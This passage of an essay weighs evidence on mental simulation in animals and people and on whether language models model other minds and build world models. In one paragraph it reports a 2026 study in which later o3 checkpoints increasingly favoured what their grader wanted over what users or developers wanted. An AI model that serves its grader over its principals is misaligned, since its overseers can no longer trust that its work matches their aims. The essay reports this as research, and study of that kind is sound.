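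A more recent experiment, at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, returned to using a single piece of food and two exits. Researchers fixed a U-shaped tube to the bars of an enclosure, with its exits lower and farther apart than in earlier versions. In their first session of 18 trials, 11 of 21 chimpanzees put a hand under each exit on at least one trial, and one did so on every trial. By the last session, eight were doing it on at least half of their trials. The chimpanzees could still have been covering every hole that produces food without thinking about where the food might go. But Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that some children may pass in a similar way, so the task no longer supports a sharp distinction between humans and other apes.

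### Rats planning routes and an ape pretending

Researchers can look for simulation in brain recordings without depending on an animal's hands. When a rat explores a maze, certain cells in its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire at certain places, so researchers can work out the rat's position from which cells are firing. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded rats that had paused at a fork. While the rat stayed where it was, the activity represented positions ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that just before rats in an open arena set off for a remembered goal, their brains often showed a sequence of activity that matched the path they were about to take.

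Rats seem to have some control over this activity. In 2023 Chongxi Lai and colleagues had rats navigate a virtual environment on a treadmill, then disconnected the treadmill so that only hippocampal activity could move the scene. The rats reached their goals by activating the pattern for the place they needed to go.

Corballis changed his mind because of evidence of this kind. In 2013 he wrote that mental time travel might not be unique to humans, because hippocampal activity in rats sometimes corresponded to places they had not visited. Suddendorf still sees a gap between humans and other animals. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that an animal may represent two possible futures without understanding that only one can happen. The rat recordings also mostly concern routes through a space, and they don't show that a rat can combine things it has never experienced together, as people do when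 they imagine blindman's bluff on a busy street.

Pretending is closer to that. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested a 43-year-old ape who could respond to spoken English. An experimenter pretended to fill two transparent cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one cup back, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), he pointed to the cup that should still have held pretend juice on 34 of 50 trials, without being rewarded for correct answers. An ape who was guessing would do that well in fewer than one in a hundred repeats of the experiment. Kanzi also kept track of a pretend grape on 31 of 45 trials. When one cup held real juice and the other only pretend juice, he chose the real juice on 14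 of 18 trials, so he wasn't simply mistaking pretend juice for real juice.

Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), suggests that Kanzi may have worked by elimination. One cup had visibly been tipped out, so if either held anything, it had to be the other. The test with real juice doesn't rule this out, since a cup of visible juice is a better choice than one that might have something in it. Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist, points out in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that two-year-olds routinely invent their own pretence, such as drinking from an empty cup, whereas Kanzi only followed a game somebody else had started. Kanzi was also a single animal who had spent decades with people. His results make it likely that an ape *can* represent something it knows isn't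 there, but they are little evidence of how often apes do so.

Tenenbaum does not treat simulation as uniquely human either. Even mice, with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, build models of the physical world that work in situations they have never encountered. On this view, people can build new models when they need them, including models of situations nobody has experienced, and use them to plan over years. The animal evidence fits this view better than the claim that simulation began with humans.

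### Guessing whether a tower will fall

The best-known evidence that adults run models of this kind concerns towers of toy blocks. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people judge whether a tower will fall by using something like a video game's physics engine, the code that calculates how objects move and collide. People don't see exactly where each block is, so in this model each simulation starts from a slightly wrong arrangement. The mind runs several simulations with different errors and bases its judgment on how many end in a fall.

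Suppose a block rests on another with its centre of mass 1 cm inside the lower block's edge, so it will stand. The viewer's estimate of its position has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. In each run, the model draws an error, shifts the block by that amount and applies the laws of physics. The block falls if the error moves its centre of mass more than 1 cm towards the edge, which happens in about 31% of runs. Ten runs might produce three falls, in which case the viewer would say that the tower will probably stand.

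If the tower has four overhangs like this, their errors are independent, and any one slip brings it down, it stays up in about 23% of runs (0.69⁴).

| Tower | Real outcome | Share of simulated towers that fall |
|---|---|---|
| One overhang, 3 cm to spare | Stands | 7% |
| One overhang, 1 cm to spare | Stands | 31% |
| Four overhangs, 1 cm to spare at each | Stands | 77% |

Exact physics gives the same answer for all three towers, while the noisy simulation makes the last one look likely to collapse. People make this mistake too. Battaglia and his co-authors showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each was to fall. Their model worked as in the example, except that it scored how much of each tower fell rather than whether it fell. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.64 for physics without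 the noise.

A high correlation doesn't prove that people reach their answers in the same way as the model. Tall towers fall more often, and a rule of thumb based on height also predicts people's answers, though less well. Better evidence is that the same model also predicted people's answers about which way the blocks would scatter, and what would happen if some blocks were heavier or somebody bumped the table. A rule about height doesn't help with those questions, but a simulation can answer them without any new learning.

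### Where simulation falls short

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two AI researchers who have criticised this work for years, argue that simulation cannot account for most everyday physical reasoning. A physics engine needs the shape and position of everything involved, but people often reason well without those details. Someone who shakes a closed jar of sand knows that the sand will stay inside, and doesn't need to track any grains to work this out. Simulating the grains would take a lot of computation to reach the same obvious conclusion. Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but think they also rely heavily on general knowledge, such as the fact that things don't pass through the walls of a closed container.

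People also make mistakes that noise can't explain. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. The ball goes straight, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Random errors added to correct physics would scatter the answers on both sides of the straight path, not bend them in the same direction. Mary Kaiser and colleagues later found that people did better when they watched moving versions and picked the one that looked natural. The students who drew curves may have been using a mistaken theory instead of running a simulation. If so, the experiment is compatible with the simulation account, but people must also have another way of answering questions about physics.

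In 2020, Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Davis and two colleagues found an error that is harder to reconcile with mental simulation. People who watched simple physical scenes often rated a combination of two events as more likely than one of those events alone. Someone who imagined a hundred runs of a scene and counted the results could not make this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each of them. In 2021, Ilona Bass and colleagues replied that people may simulate only some of the objects in a scene, usually those that the question mentions. Asking about two events would then bring more objects into the simulation and could make the combination seem more likely. This explanation is plausible, and simulating fewer objects would save effort, but it also makes the simulation theory harder to refute, because its defenders can adjust which objects they assume people leave out.

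### Reasoning without pictures

Some people cannot form voluntary mental images, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman named aphantasia in 2015. Estimates of its prevalence range from about 1% to 4%. People with aphantasia include successful scientists, engineers and artists, and many learn only as adults that other people mean it literally when they talk about picturing something. If mental simulation required images, people with aphantasia should have trouble with tasks that involve manipulating objects in the mind.

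In a standard task of this kind, people decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Lachlan Kay and colleagues found in 2024 that people with aphantasia were slower at it than others but more accurate. In 2021 Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to study photographs of rooms and then draw them from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but put the objects in the right places at about the right sizes. They seem to have remembered the layout of the room without being able to picture it.

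Aphantasia therefore counts against the idea that reasoning needs conscious pictures, but not against simulation. However, Alexei Dawes and colleagues found that people with aphantasia described both remembered events and imagined future ones in less detail. Some researchers think that people with the condition still have unconscious images and reason with them. Even if they do, what people experience when they reason doesn't reliably show what their reasoning requires.

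### Patients who could not build a scene

Amnesia is a more demanding test because it can affect the ability to construct a scenario. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist in London, and colleagues studied five patients whose memory loss came from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. They asked the patients to imagine ordinary scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay or standing in a museum, and to describe what they could see, hear and feel. Four of the five gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people did, with less detail and with disconnected fragments instead of a coherent space. Giving the patients pictures, sounds and smells did not help, so the problem was not just a lack of remembered material.

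Larry Squire and colleagues reported the opposite in 2010. Their patients, who also had damage to the hippocampus, described imagined future events in as much detail as healthy people. Squire's group suggested that the London patients might also have had damage outside the hippocampus. Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire, who had led the London study, replied that Squire's patients might have had enough working hippocampus left to imagine scenes, and that counting details might not show whether a scene was coherent. Squire's group tested scene-building directly in 2015 and again found no deficit. Because the patients are few and their damage varies, nobody has settled whether the hippocampus is necessary for imagining a scene or mainly for remembering one.

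Whoever is right about the hippocampus, the patients in London who couldn't describe a beach still had normal scores on intelligence tests. So did K.C., a Canadian whom the psychologist Endel Tulving studied for many years. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. could not recall a single event from his life or say what he might do the next day, but he could still play chess. Shayna Rosenbaum, Tulving and colleagues found in 2007 that he and another patient with a similar loss did as well as healthy people on tests of theory of mind. So adults, at least, can lose the ability to imagine their own future and still work out what somebody else believes, which is evidence against treating simulation and social modelling as a single capacity.

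Hypothetical reasoning can also survive amnesia. In 2014 Sinéad Mullally and Maguire asked amnesic patients how events might have turned out differently. The patients could change part of a story and work out plausible consequences about as well as healthy people, although they tended to avoid alternatives that required imagining a new space. They had lost the ability to imagine rich, first-person scenes but could still do a more abstract kind of "what if" reasoning. Planning a chess move or asking what would have happened if a train had been late still requires a person to follow a chain of consequences.

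Most of these patients had grown up with a healthy brain, so they might have needed vivid imagination to develop the intelligence they kept. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They could barely remember what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and write roughly as well as expected. This suggests that children can acquire a lot of knowledge without reliving events. It doesn't show that they can do so without imagination, because later tests found that at least one of the three, known as Jon, could describe imagined scenes quite well.

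Step 1 therefore holds for mental simulation only if the term means following a hypothetical from one step to the next. Adults can reason well without mental images, and probably without imagining detailed scenes of their own future, but researchers have not found anyone who reasons well and cannot follow a hypothetical. To match people in this respect, a machine would need to track the consequences of a change reliably in new situations, even when the chain of consequences is long.

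## Do language models model other minds?

Suppose a team brings a deadline forward at a meeting that Priya missed. A language model asked whether Priya knows the new date will almost certainly say correctly that she doesn't, but that answer can come from a familiar pattern in text. The evidence that it models other minds would be stronger if it had a consistent causal model, one that connected what people believe and want with what they do in the same way in every story, and could also reason backwards from an action to the belief behind it. The evidence would be stronger still if the system used that model unprompted, for example by pointing out, while drafting next week's schedule, that somebody has to tell Priya about the new date.

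Step 2 of the argument claims that present machine learning has social modelling only weakly or not at all. People who reject this claim often cite models' correct answers, while people who accept it cite models' inconsistency or failure to use social modelling. Both sides can be right about their evidence and still disagree about the claim.

### Right answers and small changes

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, tested 11 LLMs on 40 false-belief tasks in a 2024 study. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new tasks so that no model could have memorised them. Each task combined a story in which a character is mistaken, three similar stories in which the character is not, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly for all eight stories. The older models solved none, two models from 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and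 GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed in 2023 how fragile language models' success on false-belief tests could be. In one of his stories, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the person can't see inside, they will believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

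A model that can represent what people believe can still make errors like this if it fails to infer what they can see. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many of these errors to gaps in what models know about the physical world, since a model trained only on text has never looked through a transparent bag. Pi and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the errors went away when the prompt spelled out the missing inference.

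*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a range of tests, including irony, indirect requests and false beliefs. GPT-4 scored at or above the human level on many of them but was weaker at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends somebody by accident. LLaMA2-70B seemed better at this, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say the speaker didn't know something whether or not that was true, and this is the right answer to a faux pas question.

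Researchers at Meta and two universities then built ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that models get wrong. The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows* reported that even GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some sets of these stories. Because the program looks for failures, this figure doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary social questions.

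In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) changed stories more systematically. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people explain why something happened or why a character acted as they did. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks him where his side's tanks are. He wants to protect the tanks and knows that his captors expect a lie, so he truthfully tells them that the tanks are in the mountains. A full answer has to recognise the double bluff. Babarczy and colleagues removed helpful clues from some versions, including explicit mentions of what the characters were thinking, and added distractions to others, such as the soldier's concussion.

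Five models and 30 students answered questions about the stories, and a human rater scored each answer from 0 to 2. GPT-4o did about as well as the students overall, and the four older or smaller models did much worse. Removing clues lowered the scores of three of those four more than it lowered the students' scores. Distractions significantly lowered the students' scores but not GPT-4o's, although the difference between the two drops was not itself significant. Only about ten students read each version, all in a second language, and only 8 of the 34 stories were about human mental states. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers matched those of people, but it wasn't designed to show how the model reached them.

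### Reasoning models on altered stories

Most of these models answered without a long chain of reasoning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several of these newer models on classic tasks and on 14 new items based on Ullman's changes. They wrote the new items because Ullman's are public and may be in the training data.

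The models made few mistakes on the classic tasks, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake. On the altered items, two of Ullman's changes caused nearly all the complete failures. One made a container transparent, and the other put the object *on* something instead of inside it. The table separates the four items with those changes from the other ten. It shows average scores, with half credit for a nearly correct answer.

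| Model | Other altered items (10) | Object in plain view (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the plain-view items, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back he can see the flower on the suitcase, but Claude predicted that he would look on the chest. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the item is hard because solving it requires picturing the room. The summary also fits the simpler explanation that Claude recognised a famous puzzle and gave the standard answer. In either case, Claude missed a fact about the room, namely that the flower was visible.

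De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of social understanding. Their evidence is fairly thin. They compared Claude with reasoning turned on and off, but turning it off does not restore the model as it was before reasoning training. Also, with only 14 items, one answer can change a score by several points.

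They also reproduce benchmark results that show how a better score can be misleading. On a reworded set of false-belief stories, GPT-4o was right in 38.5% of cases where the character was mistaken and 80.5% of cases where the character was not. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 100% and 36% on the same two kinds of case. A system that treated every character as mistaken would score 100% and 0%, so much of the apparent progress on false beliefs may be a change in the model's default assumption. FANToM tests models on conversations in which some participants miss part of what is said, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did this for 11% of conversations and o1-preview for 44%. A change in default assumptions is unlikely to explain that improvement.

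### One model of minds or many separate habits?

GPT-4o matched the students on Strange Stories but did much worse when researchers tested whether its answers were consistent with each other. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses stories about Jason, who can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket about 50 steps away. Jason can't see inside either container, but he has beliefs about what they hold, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the true contents, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice.

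They compared these predictions with a computer model of human judgment, not with people's actual answers. In the model, Jason wants fruit he likes for as little effort as possible. GPT-4o's predictions matched this model more closely than simpler versions that ignored his beliefs, his tastes or the distance. But the task is easy to do well on, because a system that always answered "box" would be right about 85% of the time. Jason should cross the room only if he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box holds nothing else and thinks the basket holds some of the other, which is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes.

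Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same 243 cases to a film festival. Jason could see a film starting in 5 minutes or one starting in 90, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. GPT-4o's answers still matched the model of human judgment best, but less closely than before. Its predictions for the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, although every case in one had an exact counterpart in the other. Its inferences from Jason's choice about his beliefs carried over fairly well (a correlation of 0.78), but those about his tastes hardly did (0.18).

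They also tested consistency within each setting. If Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket, a consistent reasoner should infer that he dislikes apples. Given that dislike and the same beliefs, it should then predict that he will walk to the basket. GPT-4o's inferences and predictions were often inconsistent, even when the researchers accepted any explanation that would lead to the same action.

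One problem with the comparison between settings is that fifty steps and an extra 85 minutes are not equally inconvenient. Somebody with a consistent view of Jason might expect him to cross a room for an orange but not to wait that long for a romance. Another problem is that nobody has measured how consistent people are on these tasks. The tests within one setting avoid the first problem and are the strongest part of the study. However, Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expected other LLMs to behave similarly but didn't check.

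Other researchers have looked inside the network for representations of other minds. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of small open models to identify what different characters in a story believed. When they altered that activity, the models' answers about beliefs changed, which suggests that the models were using this information. GPT-4o's inconsistency is compatible with this finding, because a network could represent beliefs within each story and still lack a general rule that connects them with wants and actions.

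### Acting on what somebody believes

A language model can recognise what a person believes and still fail to use that belief to predict what the person will do. One of the tests in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) is SimpleToM, which uses short stories. In one, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. Some questions ask whether the shopper knows about the mould, and others ask whether she will pay for the can or report it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right on 99.4% of questions about mental states but only 28.9% of questions about behaviour. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model was systematically predicting that people would act on information they didn't have.

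A reminder about the character's mental state raised the model's score on behaviour to 63.2%. The model could therefore do much of the reasoning but often didn't without help. The gap varied a lot between tests and nearly disappeared on one. Saxena and colleagues published this in October 2026, but the largest of their three models has only about 20 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

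*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a coordination game to test whether language models use what they know about other minds. Suppose one player is told that it is a chef and the other that it is a surgeon. Both see the words "oven", "hospital", "knife" and "house", and must pick the same word without communicating. The best choice depends on what each player knows.

- If both players know both professions, "knife" is the natural choice because it suits both.
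- If only the chef knows the partner's profession, the chef should pick "hospital", because the surgeon has no reason to think of kitchens.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and pick "house".

Fourteen models played 90 games each, with both players using the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model, made the expected choice in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models coordinated on the expected word in only about 20–30% of games. The better-informed player often failed to allow for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about its partner's knowledge.

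Gemini 3.1 Pro had some advantages. It wrote the scenarios, so the word associations may have suited it, and it played with a copy of itself, which made its partner easier to predict. The prompts also told both players who knew what. Rocca and colleagues don't report how people would play, and many people might not think to choose the one word that fits neither profession. Even so, the result for games with unequal knowledge is hard to reconcile with the claim that present models cannot act on another player's ignorance.

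### Persuading a bot and persuading people

In most conversations, people aren't given a list of what the other person knows. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a persuader could find out what its target knew and use it. Each game had three policy proposals, and each proposal had three effects. The persuader knew all nine effects and had to get the target to choose a particular proposal, say A. The target knew only some of the effects and initially preferred C, but would have chosen B if it had known all nine. To win, the persuader had to reveal two specific facts and withhold two others.

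Disclosing facts at random rarely works. With six random disclosures, repeats allowed, the persuader has about a 22% chance of avoiding both harmful facts and, if that happens, about a 34% chance of including both useful ones. The overall chance of success is therefore 7.5%, and it is lower for any other number of random disclosures.

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the others the persuader had to ask or work it out. The targets in the first experiment were bots that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and changed their choice only when new facts justified it. In the second experiment the targets were people assigned a set of values, and in the third they were people acting on their own values.

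| Target | What the target knew and valued | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |

When the bot's knowledge and values were visible, o3 worked out which facts would change the bot's choice about three times as often as people did. When that information was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), which made it more likely to reveal something that ruined its case.

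Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal understanding of mental states and that o3 may rely on learned associations. They also accept that o3's problem could be weak planning over several steps, poor tracking of who knows what, or difficulty with a partner that doesn't converse normally. I think one of these less drastic explanations is more likely, because o3 won 65% of the games with visible beliefs, and a system with no idea of how beliefs and values lead to choices would be unlikely to do that. o3 failed to find out what it needed to know before speaking.

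That weakness mattered much less against people. When the target's beliefs were hidden, o3 persuaded people at least as often as the human persuaders did, though the differences were not significant. Moore and colleagues also calculated that, in the hidden games of the second experiment, the bot given the same facts would have chosen what the persuader wanted only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was a person or o3. So the human persuaders weren't planning carefully around their targets' beliefs either. They didn't need to, because human targets volunteered information and may have gone along with the persuader's choice when they had nothing to lose.

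The later experiments are less reliable than the first. Moore and colleagues excluded more than 40% of the games in each because the target's first choice did not match its values, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. They have also softened their claim in the February 2026 abstract that models performed "below chance" when beliefs were hidden. In the revised abstract, they report that o3 did no better than chance.

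### Behaviour outside the tests

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models that packed their messages with factual claims were the most persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual added little. A model can therefore be very persuasive without knowing much about the person it is addressing, so its success at persuasion is weak evidence of social modelling.

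Training gives models a particular incentive to pay attention to the grader that scores their answers. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

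To do this, a model has to connect what somebody wants with what it should do, which is closer to real use than answering a question about Sally. But the result doesn't necessarily show that the model thinks of the grader as having a mind, since a student can learn what an exam board rewards without imagining an examiner. The experiment also concerned what the grader wanted, not any false belief it held. And training changed whose side the models took, which is different from improving their understanding of either side.

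### Tests made for people

The Sally-Anne task appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the answer without learning to reason about beliefs. New test stories reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they can have a familiar structure. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents a program that generates new stories while controlling who sees each event. Most of the models tested were more accurate at tracking events than at tracking mental states, which suggests that their difficulty was not just with following the story. Familiarity can also lower a score, as may have happened when Claude mistook Adu's flower for a standard false-belief puzzle.

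Another objection is that psychologists developed these tests for people. When a child passes the Sally-Anne task, we can reasonably expect the child to have other social skills that usually develop alongside that ability, but we have no record of which skills accompany a pass in machines. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, found that GPT-4o could infer mental states from pictures of people's eyes. But when the faces were upside down, its mistakes differed from those people make, so it may reach similar scores through a different process.

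Even for people, tests of theory of mind may not measure what they seem to. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes an experiment in which people responded faster when a figure had the same view as they did. Researchers took this as a sign that people automatically adopt others' perspectives, but other researchers got the same effect when they replaced the figure with an arrow. Gurney also points out that very simple programs can learn to cooperate and compete without representing any mental states. Cooperative behaviour by an AI system is therefore not enough to show that it models minds.

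Critics also sometimes hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. In 2003, Boaz Keysar and colleagues had adults move objects around a set of shelves for a partner who couldn't see everything on them. Each participant had hidden a roll of tape in a bag, and the partner didn't know it was there. When the partner asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, most participants reached for the bag at least once. These adults could easily have passed the Sally-Anne task, but they didn't always use what they knew about their partner. In the persuasion games too, people failed against the bot about 70% of the time when its beliefs were hidden. So an occasional failure to use a belief doesn't show that a system has no model of minds, and o3's 6% is informative because it can be compared with people's results.

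Most of the clearest failures also come from superseded models: GPT-3.5 in Ullman's stories, GPT-4o in ExploreToM and the stories about Jason, and o3 in the persuasion games. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro has been replaced by newer models. Reasoning models have become much better at most altered false-belief stories, but a failure doesn't always disappear in the next model. Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview before o3, and both models had the same difficulty when beliefs were hidden.

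Step 2 is therefore wrong if it means that language models have no social modelling at all. They can recognise beliefs, and the better ones can use beliefs that somebody has described to them. It is more plausible that their social modelling is weak, especially when a system must realise that it doesn't know what somebody thinks and then find out. The best evidence of this comes from o3's games against a bot that never volunteered anything.

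## Do language models simulate hypothetical situations?

Step 2 also includes the claim that present machine learning has at most a weak form of mental simulation. LeCun makes this claim most bluntly. In an interview with anneliesgamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called reasoning "a kind of search" and argued that LLMs cannot search for an answer because they just produce one token after another. The interviewer added that this is because LLMs have no model to search through.

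In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). People moving a sofa up a narrow staircase use a world model when they imagine tilting the sofa, realise it would jam at the turn, and decide to take the legs off first. The search consists of trying different actions in the model and comparing the results.

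The criticism therefore has two parts, that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions and that they can't search among possible actions. A system can have one ability without the other. For example, a weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere but doesn't search for anything. LeCun exempts mathematics and coding from this criticism, because much of the reasoning in them consists of manipulating symbols.

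### A board and a street map inside the network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence learns anything about what produced the sequence. They used Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. They trained a small transformer on about 20 million games, each written as a list of squares such as D3 and C5. The lists did not mention a board, colours or the rule about trapping discs. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only about one time in 10,000.

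To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. They ran games through the trained network and trained the probe to predict, from the activity after each move, whether a given square was empty, black or white. On new games the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

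A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe read a different colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using its representation of the board to predict them. But that representation covers only the current position, and LeCun's definition also requires predicting what would happen after a move that nobody has made.

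In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can give good answers while having a very poor model. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks' directions were nearly always valid. To test whether the directions were consistent with a single map, the researchers compared routes that ended at the same junction. The same turns should be possible after each of these routes, but the networks often allowed different ones. When the researchers reconstructed the map that one network's directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others.

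An incoherent map matters when something changes. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (September 2025) reports that blocking 1% of the streets made performance collapse. According to Vafa, it fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. The article attributes this to "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb that work in particular places and may contradict one another.

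In 2025, Vafa's group found a similar problem in a transformer trained on simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The transformer had learned to predict the planets' paths without learning a general explanation for them.

Training data explain part of the difference between these results. On Vafa's tests, a network trained on random Othello games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal much less about the rules. Training on sensible taxi routes causes the same problem, since they rarely show what happens after a wrong turn.

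These networks were also tiny compared with a commercial LLM, and were trained only on moves or turns. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented a word that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. Choosing an ending and writing towards it is a simple kind of planning, so LeCun's claim that LLMs "just produce" a token is too strong. But this is much simpler than trying out several courses of action and comparing where they lead.

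### Why a capable agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of distant goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design.

Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to another state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

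Suppose an action leads from one state to another with true probability *P*. The theorem guarantees that somebody who knows only how the agent would act on different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. An agent that can handle deeper goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

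The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot has to push a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet either by raising its left arm and then getting the door open *at most* *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or by raising its right arm and then getting it open *more than* *k* times. A competent robot raises its right arm when *k* is 50, because more than 50 openings are likely, and its left arm when *k* is 90. The researcher varies *k*, finds that the robot switches at about 70, and so learns from the robot's choices alone how often the door opens. A robot without that information could not keep choosing well.

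The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, that the probabilities never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a simple environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to reach more distant goals.

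This theorem supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model. But it applies to every design, so it undermines the inference that LLMs can't have a world model because of how they work. If an LLM agent can reach a wide range of distant goals in some environment, it has a predictive model of that environment. The dispute is then about whether LLM agents can reach such goals.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent *uses* its model to plan. An impossibly large table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need a model. An LLM working as an agent has to pursue goals many steps away, so this exception doesn't cover it, even though it works by predicting the next token.

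An agent can also know what usually follows each action without fully understanding causes. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can reach new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two features that change together affects the other. It needs to know this to cope when the environment changes, and many counterfactuals depend on the same knowledge.

### Running a scenario forward in writing

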